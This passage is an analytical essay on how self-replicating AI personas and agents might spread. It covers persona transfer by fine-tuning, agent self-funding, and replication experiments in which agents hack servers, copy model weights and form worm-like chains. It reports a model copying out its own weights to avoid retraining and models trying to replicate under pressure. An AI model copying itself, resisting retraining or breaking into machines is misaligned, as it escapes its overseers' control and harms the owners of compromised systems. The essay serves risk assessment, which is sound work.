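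Lopez's reply reasonably defends the word "parasite", but the commenter's point is more useful for the comparison with viruses. A person has to decide to paste a seed into a chat or post it on Reddit, whereas a cell copies a virus without making any decision. How fast a persona spreads therefore depends on what people believe about it, which the biology of viruses doesn't help predict.

### Is the persona the virus or the symptom?

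Lopez treats the persona as the thing that acts and the model as what it runs on. She reasons that most large models can keep an existing persona going, so the persona stays the same when the model changes.

*Persona Parasitology*, an essay by Raymond Douglas, asks what the science of parasites would predict about Spiral Personas. Douglas thinks the parasite is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people, rather than the AI persona itself. He reasons that neither the persona nor a user under its influence is what multiplies. He treats the persona as a symptom that appears when the pattern gets into a model. He describes the pattern as "more like a virus than a bacterium" because it cannot move or act by itself.

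If Douglas is right, the persona's intentions tell us little about the pattern. A persona might sincerely want friendship and peaceful coexistence, and might say so to everyone. The pattern behind it could still be one that persists because it spreads aggressively and uses up its hosts' time. The persona would not have to lie for this to happen. Douglas concludes that we cannot judge the danger by how nice a persona seems, or even by how nice it is. (He goes on to predict how such patterns will change and how harmful they will become, which is a separate matter.)

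Douglas has the better answer to which part is the virus. The copies that cause further copies here are seeds, spores and posts. The persona writes many of them, but they can still be the virus, just as a cough is a symptom of influenza and also spreads it. By the same reasoning, BobClaw's identity files are the replicator, even though the running agent does all the copying.

In a footnote, Douglas suggests that prions may be an even better comparison than viruses. A prion is a misfolded protein that spreads by making existing proteins of the same kind misfold in the same way. Prions contain no genes and can appear spontaneously.

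The prion comparison also raises doubt about how much the personas spread in 2025. Lopez found that the main themes seemed to arise independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts. She also found that GPT-4o was nearly the only model to produce Spiral Personas without a prompt designed to elicit them, and the sudden rise in cases in early April came shortly after an update to the model on 27 March. This suggests that many cases arose because people were using the same model, which tended toward the same character, rather than because one user passed a persona to another. Lopez did not trace who got a persona from whom, so her cases can't be used to calculate a reproduction number.

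### What counts as the same AI?

Before we can count infections, we have to decide what counts as a single infection. *The Pando Problem*, Kulveit's essay on what makes one AI distinct from another, illustrates the difficulty with Pando, an aspen grove in Utah. Pando has about 47,000 genetically identical trees growing from one root system. Whether it is one organism or 47,000 depends on why you are asking.

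With AI, the individual could be a single conversation, every conversation that uses the same weights, a family of models that keeps its name and general character through several updates, or a character that moves to different weights. Kulveit expects that people could recreate a character fairly faithfully by fine-tuning another model (training it further) on enough examples of how the character behaves.

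Suppose BobClaw's descendants occupy a hundred servers and all use one provider's model. There are now a hundred sets of identity files, but the weights haven't multiplied, because the provider is running the same model as before. The agents also edit their own files, so after a few weeks they may all be different. Counting either files or weights is valid, but we have to choose one before we can calculate a reproduction number.

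A dispute over the term "personality self-replicator" involves the same problem. A commenter on eggsyntax's essay, apparently Kulveit (he refers to *The Pando Problem* as his own), asked for a different name. He would call an OpenClaw agent a scaffolded system, meaning a model together with its tools, prompts and memory. He argued that "personality" sounds too much like "persona", and that a persona usually depends on a prompt and a set of weights together.

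eggsyntax replied that a scaffolded system includes the model, and that the whole point of the new term is that the model does not need to be copied. Nor does most of the scaffold, which anyone can download. Only the identity files do. eggsyntax admitted that the similarity between the two words was unfortunate but thought readers could cope with it.

The reply is right about what has to move, but the objection identifies a weakness, because identity files do not fully determine a personality. Another commenter pointed out that Claude has a fairly limited range of characters, whatever prompt it gets. If BobClaw's files moved to a server running a different model, the new agent would have BobClaw's name, memories and instructions but might behave quite differently.

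### Moving a persona to other weights

In April 2026, researchers tested whether a persona could direct its own move to another model. They took an "Awakened" persona from Reddit, of the type Lopez had described, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations until it readily adopted the persona. This fine-tuned model was the starting point for the move.

The persona then planned its own copy with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. Claude explained what fine-tuning could do, asked the persona what a successor should preserve, and turned the answers into a specification. Next, Claude played the user in 50 new conversations, and the persona supplied the replies. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on those 50 conversations alone. They also used them to fine-tune Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

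One test measured what the training had done to the weights. Without any prompt describing the persona, each model rated seven descriptions of its own identity from −2 to +2. The score for the Awakened identity minus the average of the other six was −1.08 for ordinary GPT-4o, +0.88 for the version trained on the researchers' conversations and +1.38 for the version trained on the persona's own conversations. Each figure comes from only four trials. Llama barely changed, from +0.25 before training to +0.42 after.

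In the other test, the original persona saw pairs of answers to 50 questions, one from itself and one from a copy, and had to pick its own. The original and the copy both had the prompt describing the persona. The original picked correctly 29 times out of 50 against the GPT-4o copy and 26 times against the Llama copy. Random guessing would be right about 25 times.

The researchers conclude that the copying worked, and for GPT-4o the ratings do suggest that the persona chose effective training material. The recognition test is much weaker evidence, because the prompt alone was evidently enough to produce a good imitation. When the persona faced ordinary GPT-4o with the same prompt and none of the new training, it picked its own answer only 11 times out of 50, usually mistaking the untrained model for itself. The prompt may also explain the Llama result, since the researchers report no such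 comparison for an untrained Llama. Without the prompt, the persona could tell itself from the GPT-4o copy 49 times out of 50.

The choice of judge adds more uncertainty. Under an earlier wording of the question, the persona chose the Llama copy over itself 74% of the time, apparently because it favored exaggerated versions of itself. The researchers then reworded the question to warn against caricatures. A score of 29 out of 50 is also compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 72%, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

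The persona had help replicating. The researchers gave it a capable assistant, access to fine-tuning and a model to move into, and the assistant raised the subject of a successor. The persona did not have to find a host, pay for anything or avoid notice. The experiment stopped after one generation, so it is unknown whether the copy could have directed the making of another copy.

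## How easily could an agent spread while using a model run by someone else?

When researchers helped a persona move to another model, they supplied the new host and paid for it. Each copy of an agent like BobClaw, which copies only its identity files, would need a place to run, access to a model, and money to pay for both. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that this is achievable because the files are tiny, setting up a server is routine work for current models, and people are already trying many ways for agents to earn money. The evidence about files and servers is fairly good, but there is much less evidence that agents can earn money, and a copy that can't pay will eventually stop running.

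### What each copy needs

Hosting costs little because the server only has to run the scaffold, so a free or low-end one will do. Opening an account can be harder than paying for one. A commenter on the essay said that almost every agent they had used failed a common CAPTCHA unless it had outside help. BobClaw avoids this problem because Alice already has an account.

Inference costs more, and the bill grows for as long as the agent runs. Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The scaffold resends the accumulated text at every step, so a long task can use many times more tokens than the agent writes. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent might pay for its own operation, and cites one company's figure of roughly a dollar an hour for running its model. The strongest models are likely to cost more.

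Unlike a cell whose ribosomes a virus is using, a model provider can charge for the use of its model and keep a record of what the agent had it produce. An influenza particle can wait between cells without using any energy, and BobClaw's files could similarly sit on a disk at almost no cost. But BobClaw can't do anything, including copy itself, until somebody pays for a model to read those files.

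At first, an agent could spend its owner's money, using a saved card or a browser still logged in to a payment service. eggsyntax lists prediction markets, freelance jobs, new cryptocurrency tokens, scams and requests for donations as later sources of money. Cryptocurrency suits agents because anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend the money in it without showing identification to a bank. According to Qu and colleagues, some companies that sell inference or rent out servers accept cryptocurrency.

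### When does a copy survive?

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when, over a period such as a week:

expected income ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

Theft lowers the right-hand side. An agent that uses a stolen account leaves the bill to the account's owner, until the owner notices.

One of their examples gives a rough idea of how small an agent's profit could be. A LinkedIn user reported that an agent had written and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At a dollar an hour, running an agent all week costs $168, which leaves about $32 for everything else. The hourly rate is for a particular model, which the blogging agent may not have used, and the earnings are self-reported. A hundred copies writing similar posts would also compete for the same readers, so each would probably earn less.

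An agent that covers its costs survives, but the population grows only if each agent starts, on average, more than one copy that also covers its costs. In the epidemic model, R is the number of copies an agent starts in its lifetime multiplied by the chance that a copy becomes self-supporting. If an agent starts 20 copies and one in 25 succeeds, R is 0.8 and the population dies out, however easy copying is. Qu and colleagues give a similar condition, that agents must start viable copies faster than anyone takes them down. Among early agents, more copies may well stop because they run out of money than because someone takes them down.

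A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* considered an agent with one ether, a unit of cryptocurrency, and estimated that it would buy about 500 million tokens of inference. The agent could give the whole ether to one copy or divide it among 100. The table assumes that each copy uses 50,000 tokens per step and takes one step every half hour, about as often as OpenClaw wakes an agent.

| | One copy | 100 copies |
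|---|---|---|
| Inference for each copy | 500 million tokens | 5 million tokens |
| Steps each copy can take | 10,000 | 100 |
| Time before the money runs out | About 7 months | About 2 days |
| Successes needed for R above 1 | Impossible with this money alone | More than 1 in 100 |

The commenter expected agents to choose many copies, and thought 5 million tokens would probably be enough because no model can read nearly that much at once. But the amount a model can read at once is the wrong comparison, because the agent pays again at every step. A hundred steps is not many in which to open accounts, find work and get paid. (Some providers charge less for text they have just processed, which would stretch the budget.)

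The commenter's other reason for dividing the money is better. Agents are bad at keeping money, and if somebody tricks one copy out of its funds, the other 99 still have theirs. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) supports the claim that agents are bad at keeping money. It tested agents that had wallets and could buy data, and when a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, they did so in 52 of 108 encounters. But dividing the money protects the other copies only if the same trick doesn't work on them, as the commenter acknowledged. Copies with the same files and model would often fall for the same trick.

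Viruses also produce many cheap offspring, most of which never infect anything, but the cell supplies the materials for all of them.

### Testing the separate skills

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tests the abilities an agent would need to replicate. It covers obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy to run on new machines, and keeping it running there. An agent that uses a model run by someone else does not need to obtain the weights. The Institute tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

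The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families. This scoring is generous because a model gets credit if any of ten attempts works, so one that succeeded on only 7% of single attempts would still score above 50%.

The models were good at using cloud companies' websites, choosing suitably sized servers and handling cryptocurrency payments. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a simulated version of the identity check that financial companies run on new customers, though the Institute expected better image generators to change that. They also struggled to set up agents that would keep running. Some failures may have come more from unwillingness than inability, since models sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on, or skipped parts that seemed unethical.

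UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. Success rates rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. Models were still best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at running copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

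A real attempt would need several steps to succeed in a row. If four independent steps each had a 60% chance of success, all four would succeed about 13% of the time, although an agent could often retry a failed step. Some of the tasks, though, are harder than anything BobClaw has to do. In one, each copy must run model weights on its own machine and then make further copies, whereas BobClaw needs only an account with a provider. BobClaw would still have to keep its copies running, which was one of the models' weak points. All these scores are for models more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of what agents in late 2026 cannot do.

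### Have any agents supported themselves?

Conway Research describes its open-source project, Automaton, as a self-improving, self-replicating agent that needs no human operator, and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." COAI Research's *Position* calls the project's claims provocative, and so far they are unproven. Requiring an agent to pay its way doesn't show that any agent has earned enough to do so. The creator, who goes by Sigil, also wrote of buying more servers so that there would be "more homes" for automatons, so a person was investing in at least some of the hosting. According to eggsyntax, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to explain why the project was a bad idea but did not change Sigil's mind.

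Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024, provides better evidence. Its agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to raise money and create successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls an agent's income and running costs its "digital metabolism". Spafford denied that computer viruses have a metabolism, but an agent that has to earn its running costs comes closer to having one. The paper also describes an earlier study in which some Spore.fun agents survived real market pressure and others went extinct. So some agents with wallets do last for a while, but their tokens bring in money only while people want to buy them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that most such projects rely on a single source of income, typically meme coins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes or internet fads). A change in one platform's rules could end that income.

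The number of supposedly independent agents is also a poor guide to how many are active. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined agents registered under ERC-8004, a standard for giving agents an identity on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Empty placeholders made up 49.5% of the registrations. Another 47.0% were complete but apparently made from templates, and showed little later activity. Only 0.9% counted as genuine.

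*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed cryptocurrency investment agents and found that the vast majority do not trade autonomously. It also notes that blockchain records show what an agent did, but not who or what initiated it. A steadily profitable wallet is therefore weak evidence that an agent earned the money without help.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) comes closer to a complete cycle. It describes file-distribution software that buys servers with Bitcoin and copies itself onto them, starting from one server that a person sets up. Its developers ran the actual code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server market before any full-scale live release. Such a test can show that the code works, but not that enough real customers would pay for the service. The copies follow inherited economic settings, which suggests that replication through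 rented servers might not need a language model or its inference bills.

In March 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sustaining agents existed yet. They interpreted existing benchmarks as showing that agents can earn more than they cost on a range of tasks. However, most of those benchmarks give agents isolated tasks and leave out the work of finding customers and keeping accounts open. Qu and colleagues also argue that an agent need only be profitable in a narrow field, or some of the time. That may be enough for a few agents to survive, but it is less convincing as an explanation of how agents could reach large numbers, because copies in a narrow field would soon compete with each other.

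In the discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators* that same month, one commenter gave even odds that such agents would appear by the end of 2026. eggsyntax put the chance that they would cause serious harm that year below 20%, not counting scams that people start.

### The Cline incident

The tampered Cline package that installed OpenClaw showed how quickly somebody can put agent software on other people's machines. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, an outsider used a stolen credential to publish the package on 17 February 2026, and the OpenClaw installation was the only meaningful change. Cline replaced the package after about eight hours.

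StepSecurity, a security company, reported about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be lower, because one machine can download a package more than once, and automated systems that build software often do. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

There is no sign that any installation of the agent produced another, so R was zero as far as anyone knows. Lemmer-Webber adds that OpenClaw seems to have arrived without specific instructions. The attacker had delivered a scaffold without the identity files or inference it needed to work.

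Rizwan describes the installation as harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. StepSecurity was more worried, because OpenClaw stays on the machine after the user removes or updates Cline, starts again when the machine restarts, and could expose stored credentials on systems that build software. StepSecurity's view seems more reasonable, because software with that much access is a risk even when it is installed without instructions. An agent with instructions would have been able to run on users' machines for free.

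### Dependence on the provider

Lack of initiative may limit agents' spread as much as lack of money. A commenter who used an OpenClaw agent for research found it passive, and said it often would not do even what they wanted without asking permission first. The commenter thought an agent running on one of the best commercial models would fail to spread itself even if its owner told it to, because the model would refuse. This reluctance makes an accidental outbreak less likely, but it offers less protection against someone who chooses a more compliant model.

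The same commenter doubted that income from cryptocurrency scams could pay for many agents, since an effective one needed an expensive model. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says that nobody could turn off an agent that had left its developer's systems and was running on outside hardware, because either it pays for the service or the people paying don't know it is there. But the company that rents out the hardware can turn it off, whether or not the customer has paid. Aguirre's argument is stronger for an agent hidden in somebody else's account, at least until that person notices the charges.

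In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls the fear of self-replicating models completely unrealistic because the best ones need massive data centers. That is a good objection to the idea that a model could spread by copying its weights, but an agent that rents its model doesn't need its own data center. The need for massive data centers does mean that few companies can supply the strongest models, and each of them can refuse an agent's requests.

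If all of BobClaw's descendants depended on one provider, as smallpox depended on humans, that provider could cut them all off at once, but it would first have to recognize them. eggsyntax notes that providers together handle tens of trillions of tokens a day and that successful agents would try to blend in.

An agent can also change providers, since its files work with many models. In March 2026, eggsyntax thought this would help only a little at first, because only the most advanced models could run an agent for long and few companies offered them. The commenter who had found OpenClaw passive expected open-weight models to match the best models of March 2026 within six to nine months. This is plausible, since UK AISI's report cites outside estimates that open models are four to eight months behind. UK AISI also says that people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals,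 which would weaken the protection those refusals provide.

Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so one company's refusal to serve an agent would not be enough to stop it. Each company would still charge for inference and could keep records. To avoid both, the agent would have to run the model itself, on a machine powerful enough to hold the weights.

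## How easily could an agent spread by carrying its own model with it?

An agent that runs its own model doesn't need a model provider, but each copy needs a powerful enough machine. Since late 2024, several groups have tested whether agents can install working models on new machines, and success rates have risen quickly. But the researchers chose machines that were easy to break into and had suitable hardware, so their results are weak evidence about how many such machines an agent could find outside a laboratory.

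### The Fudan tests

In the best-known early tests, reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models the tools to operate a computer and told each to copy itself. One model was from Meta and had 70 billion weights, and the other was from Alibaba and had 72 billion. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, the Meta model produced a separate, working copy in five of ten trials and the Alibaba model in nine. The agents coped with missing files and conflicting programs. The researchers warned that AI systems might eventually "form an AI species" and work together against humans.

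*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that there were few trials and that the task was rather trivial. The agent had to copy a running system to another filesystem in about 30 steps, mostly by writing code and typing commands, which language models do well. The criticism seems fair, since the agents did not have to break into anything or find any hardware.

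In a March 2025 follow-up, the Fudan group found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves when told to. One model with only 32 billion weights succeeded 70% of the time. As before, it had direct access to the place where the copy would run.

### Breaking in first

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by Palisade Research in May 2026, added a step missing from earlier tests, which was breaking into another machine. Each agent started on one machine and had to take over a second, which ran a website with one deliberate flaw, then install a model and a scaffold there. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy of the model answered requests. The agent got its instructions at the start and no human help afterward.

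In this work, only the Qwen models copied their own weights. Press reports quoted the paper's success rates of 81% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4. Those rates are for installing a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model that the researchers had put on the first machine. Anthropic keeps the weights of Claude Opus 4.6 private.

| Agent's model | Weights it copied | Attempts, without refusals | Full control of the target | Working copy |
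|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes the commentator Casanova-Mazet, who considers the rise from 6% to 81% the truly new part. The table shows that the rise came entirely from models getting better at copying themselves and getting the copy running. Opus 4, the oldest Claude model tested, took control of the target every time but usually failed to transfer the weights or get the model running. Because the targets were so easy, these figures can't show whether later Claude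 models became better at breaking in.

The highest success rate for an agent that carries its own model is 33%, from one of the smallest models tested. That figure is based on 48 attempts, so the true rate could be from about 22% to 47%.

The percentages also exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. The higher figure, which excludes refusals, is more relevant to an attacker, who can use a model that doesn't refuse, while the 7% figure is more relevant to a model that nobody has tried to make compliant.

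### Copies that make copies

An agent can keep spreading only if its copies can make further copies. To test this, Palisade's researchers saved machines that the larger Qwen model had captured and set up, and started new attacks from them. Again excluding refusals, the success rate was 9% in the second generation and 6% in the third. The model refused 327 of 421 times in the third generation.

The researchers also ran a chain of copies without stepping in between generations. Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India. Each target had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it while the last copy was still working.

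This shows that a self-contained agent can reproduce for three generations, but not how often that would happen. If each step had the 33% success rate from the single-machine test, all three would succeed about once in 27 tries. Each copy also had only one target, so the reproduction number could not have gone above 1 however well the agents did.

### A worm on a small network

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow released *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm whose copies could spread in any direction. It used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most large models). The test network had 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Every machine had at least one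 planted flaw.

In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm took full control of an average of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and started a copy of its agent on 20.4 of them. (The paper gives the first figure as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%.) Some lines of descent reached seven generations. Across all runs, 954 attempts produced 306 new copies, or about one in three. The most common problem was that the model chose a suitable attack and then made mistakes in the code. It also struggled to install itself, and the researchers gave it ready-made tools for that part.

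A classic worm comes with a fixed set of attacks, and people can stop it by patching the flaws those attacks exploit. This worm devised an attack for each machine it reached. It could use flaws that became public after its model was trained, if it had access to the published descriptions. On three machines with such flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A patch that would have stopped Slammer might therefore block only one of the ways this worm could spread.

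For the epidemic model, the experiment measured how fast infected machines infect others but not how long they stay infected, because the network had no antivirus software and nobody removed the worm. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, and its growth was roughly linear at first. That works out at about 0.35 new copies a day per infected machine.

Palisade's paper cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. If defenders removed each copy after 10 days, R would be about 3.5 and the worm would spread. If they removed each copy after two days, R would be 0.7 and the worm would die out. These are rough estimates for a network in which every machine is vulnerable and can reach every other. R would be lower in a better-defended network, because copies would spend much of their time on machines they couldn't enter. Guan and colleagues chose not to give the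 worm any means of hiding, but an attacker might add one, which would raise R.

### Does a new infection cost nothing?

Guan and colleagues claim that "the attacker's marginal cost per new infection is zero", meaning that each additional infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs its model on stolen computing power. The saving comes from the theft, and an attacker who paid for the hardware would gain little from having the worm carry a model. Palisade's researchers put the rent for a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, which is at least as much as the dollar an hour that an agent might pay a provider.

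In terms of the attacker's money, the claim is plausible, because the owners of the captured machines pay for the electricity and the hardware.

The main experiment did not test whether the worm could spread by carrying its own model. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several copies of the network at once, so they hosted the worm's model on a shared pool of their own GPUs in all 15 runs. In a separate test, the worm tried to set up its model on captured machines with GPUs and succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their spreading times may be optimistic for an attacker who starts with one suitable machine.

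Even when growth costs no money, it can be limited by the supply of GPUs. Only 5 of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs. Copies on the other 28 had to send their model calls to a machine with one, and a single target can take hundreds of calls. At a success rate of 22 in 32, only about one captured machine in ten would add a working model to the worm's supply, while the rest would add to the demand. Unless the worm kept finding GPUs, each new copy would leave less computing power for the others, and the population would slow down.

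Creating the first copy also takes work. The worm relied on an elaborate scaffold that a team of specialists developed, and the researchers withheld its details to make it harder to reproduce. An attacker would have to develop a scaffold only once, or could get the code from somebody else, so the barrier is lower for later attackers. In the Palisade tests, the scaffolds for the open-weight models were ordinary programming tools that anyone can download, but the targets were simpler.

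Classic worms already spread at almost no marginal cost, as Guan and colleagues point out. Tailoring an attack to each machine that cheaply would be new. Until now, tailored attacks have taken skilled people and a lot of time, so attackers have mostly saved them for valuable targets.

### Fifteen television boxes

If machines with good GPUs are too rare, an agent might be able to use less powerful machines. In a study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Their evidence comes from three separate tests, and no single system did everything the tests covered.

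The first test was about computing power. The researchers bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and connected them. They divided Gemma4-26B, a model with 26 billion weights, among the boxes because it was too big for any one of them. The connected boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a page of 500 tokens takes about 21 minutes. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？* that people did all the buying, connecting and setting up.

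In the second test, a model with 9 billion weights had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware, from small developer boards to large servers. This is probably the most important of the three results for how widely an agent could spread, because malware authors usually have to prepare for each type in advance.

In the third test, on spreading, the researchers placed an agent on one of eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, an agent using the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models completed the process without GLM-5.2's help.

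GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. The agent installed a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on each device, but that model did not direct any further copying. In this respect the agent was more like BobClaw than a worm that carries its own model, and turning off the outside server would have stopped it.

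The devices also had no password protection. For this reason, Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success, in a passage quoted by La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under someone's control), has already infected more than two million badly protected devices, most of them Android TV boxes. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier explains that manufacturers make such devices cheaply and that owners can often fix a flaw only by buying a new device. He doesn't consider the risk new, but expects AI to increase its speed and scale.

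### A model in fifteen pieces

A divided model is an odd kind of virus. When Slammer infected a machine, that machine could immediately infect others by itself. A TV box with a fifteenth of a model can't do anything until the other fourteen are running and connected to it. If each box were on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all fifteen would be on together only 46% of the time. An agent could keep spare copies of each piece, but would then need more boxes. (Some plant viruses have a similar problem, because they pack their genes into several separate particles and need all of them for a full infection.)

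All this effort would yield little computing power. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that a network the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B, which together would produce as much output as roughly 40 H100s, a powerful type of GPU. Renting 40 H100s costs $100 to $160 an hour at the prices in the Palisade paper, so someone who controlled two million devices could probably make more money by using them for something else.

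This is a good argument against criminals using TV boxes for computing power, but it applies less to a replicator that only has to keep running. Anthropic notes that such an agent could also use a mixture of devices and put models only on the better ones.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

The models that can manage the whole process are currently too large for cheap devices, and smaller models make too many mistakes. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up soon. If models with up to 30 billion weights keep improving at their historical rate, they should match GLM-5.2 on this kind of test by the end of 2026. Replicators that carry a small model "may be possible soon after".

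Some news coverage went further than the forecast. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report, says small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. The forecast is only that they will reach GLM-5.2's level, which Anthropic measured on unprotected devices with the model running elsewhere. In November, La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical.

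The forecast extends a trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. A small model could match GLM-5.2's score on the index and still be worse at a long job with many steps, where one mistake can ruin the whole job. But the Palisade results make rapid progress by small models plausible. Qwen3.5-35B produced no working copies in 25 attempts, while its successor of the same size produced 4 in 31.

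Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to what open-weight models might do. Outside researchers should therefore repeat the tests, but this motive isn't a reason to dismiss the company's claims, especially as its own researchers reported the test's main weakness. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

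### Compared with a classic worm

| | Speed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | Infections doubled every 8.5 seconds | The internet |
| Code Red (2001) | Infections doubled about every 37 minutes | The internet |
| Palisade's agents | 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy | Prepared servers with GPUs |
| Guan and colleagues' worm | About 5 days to reach half of 33 machines | Prepared network |
| 9-billion-weight model on TV boxes | 28 to 51 hours to set up a model | Anthropic's estimate |
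| 26-billion-weight model on TV boxes | 71 to 150 hours to set up a model | Anthropic's estimate |

The figures measure different things, but they differ by enough to be informative. On TV boxes, an AI worm would be thousands of times slower than Slammer. Schneier's prediction of greater speed therefore looks wrong for this kind of attack, though AI may still speed up hacking in general. On powerful servers, Palisade's agents were not much slower than Code Red, even though they were copying many gigabytes. This means the worm would be slow on TV boxes because it has to run its model on them, not because it has to carry the model with it.

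Tom's Hardware correctly calculates that infecting two million devices would take agents about 6,300 years of work in total, even at 28 hours each. The spread itself would take far less time, because the agents would work simultaneously. If every agent set up one more in 28 hours, their number would double in that time, and going from one to two million would take 21 doublings, or about 25 days. The 26-billion-weight model, at 15 boxes per copy, would need between 50 and 106 days to reach 133,000 copies. Both estimates leave out failed attempts, the time needed to break in, and any efforts to stop the spread, and they assume that suitable devices never run short.

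An attacker who wanted speed would probably combine the two approaches, using ordinary code to do the routine work in seconds and having the worm consult a model when something unexpected happens. Tom's Hardware suggests this arrangement, and the ready-made installation tools in Guan and colleagues' worm were a step toward it. With this arrangement, most infected machines would never need a model.

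### Instructions to copy

In all these experiments, people told the agents to spread, so the experiments tested ability. Palisade's study did not examine whether a model would try to spread without being told.

Two experiments bear on whether an agent would try to copy itself. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure in their work and had access to a system for managing servers. In the other, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, it then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Both experiments made copying an obvious response, so they show that a model can treat copying as a means to another end, but not that agents in ordinary use are likely to do so.

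### How many hosts are there?

Even an agent with clear instructions needs a server that can run its model. Palisade's agents had the name of their target, which was easy to break into and had the necessary GPUs and disk space. Outside the laboratory, the researchers expect the main bottleneck to be finding servers with suitable GPUs that an agent can reach and break into. They say such servers are a small fraction of those on the internet but don't give a number.

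Code Red and Slammer spread more easily because many hosts ran the same software. An agent that can work out a new attack for each machine doesn't need that uniformity, so a mix of systems protects hosts less than it did in 2003. But the agent does need hosts with enough memory and computing power to run its model, and for now that probably excludes far more machines than differences in software would.

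This limit is likely to weaken. Palisade's researchers point out that capable models are getting smaller and that more machines have GPUs. Qwen3.6-27B, which spread from Canada to India, is already small enough to run on a high-end consumer GPU.

An agent might also use a model already installed on the machine it infects. It would then need neither a provider nor weights of its own, so it could be small. Import AI (2025) describes a malware prototype that did this successfully, after some help from its developer. At the time, the approach was practical only on powerful desktops and a new class of PCs with dedicated AI hardware, because most computers had no model installed and no chip strong enough to run one.

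## Can instructions pass from one agent to another like an infection?

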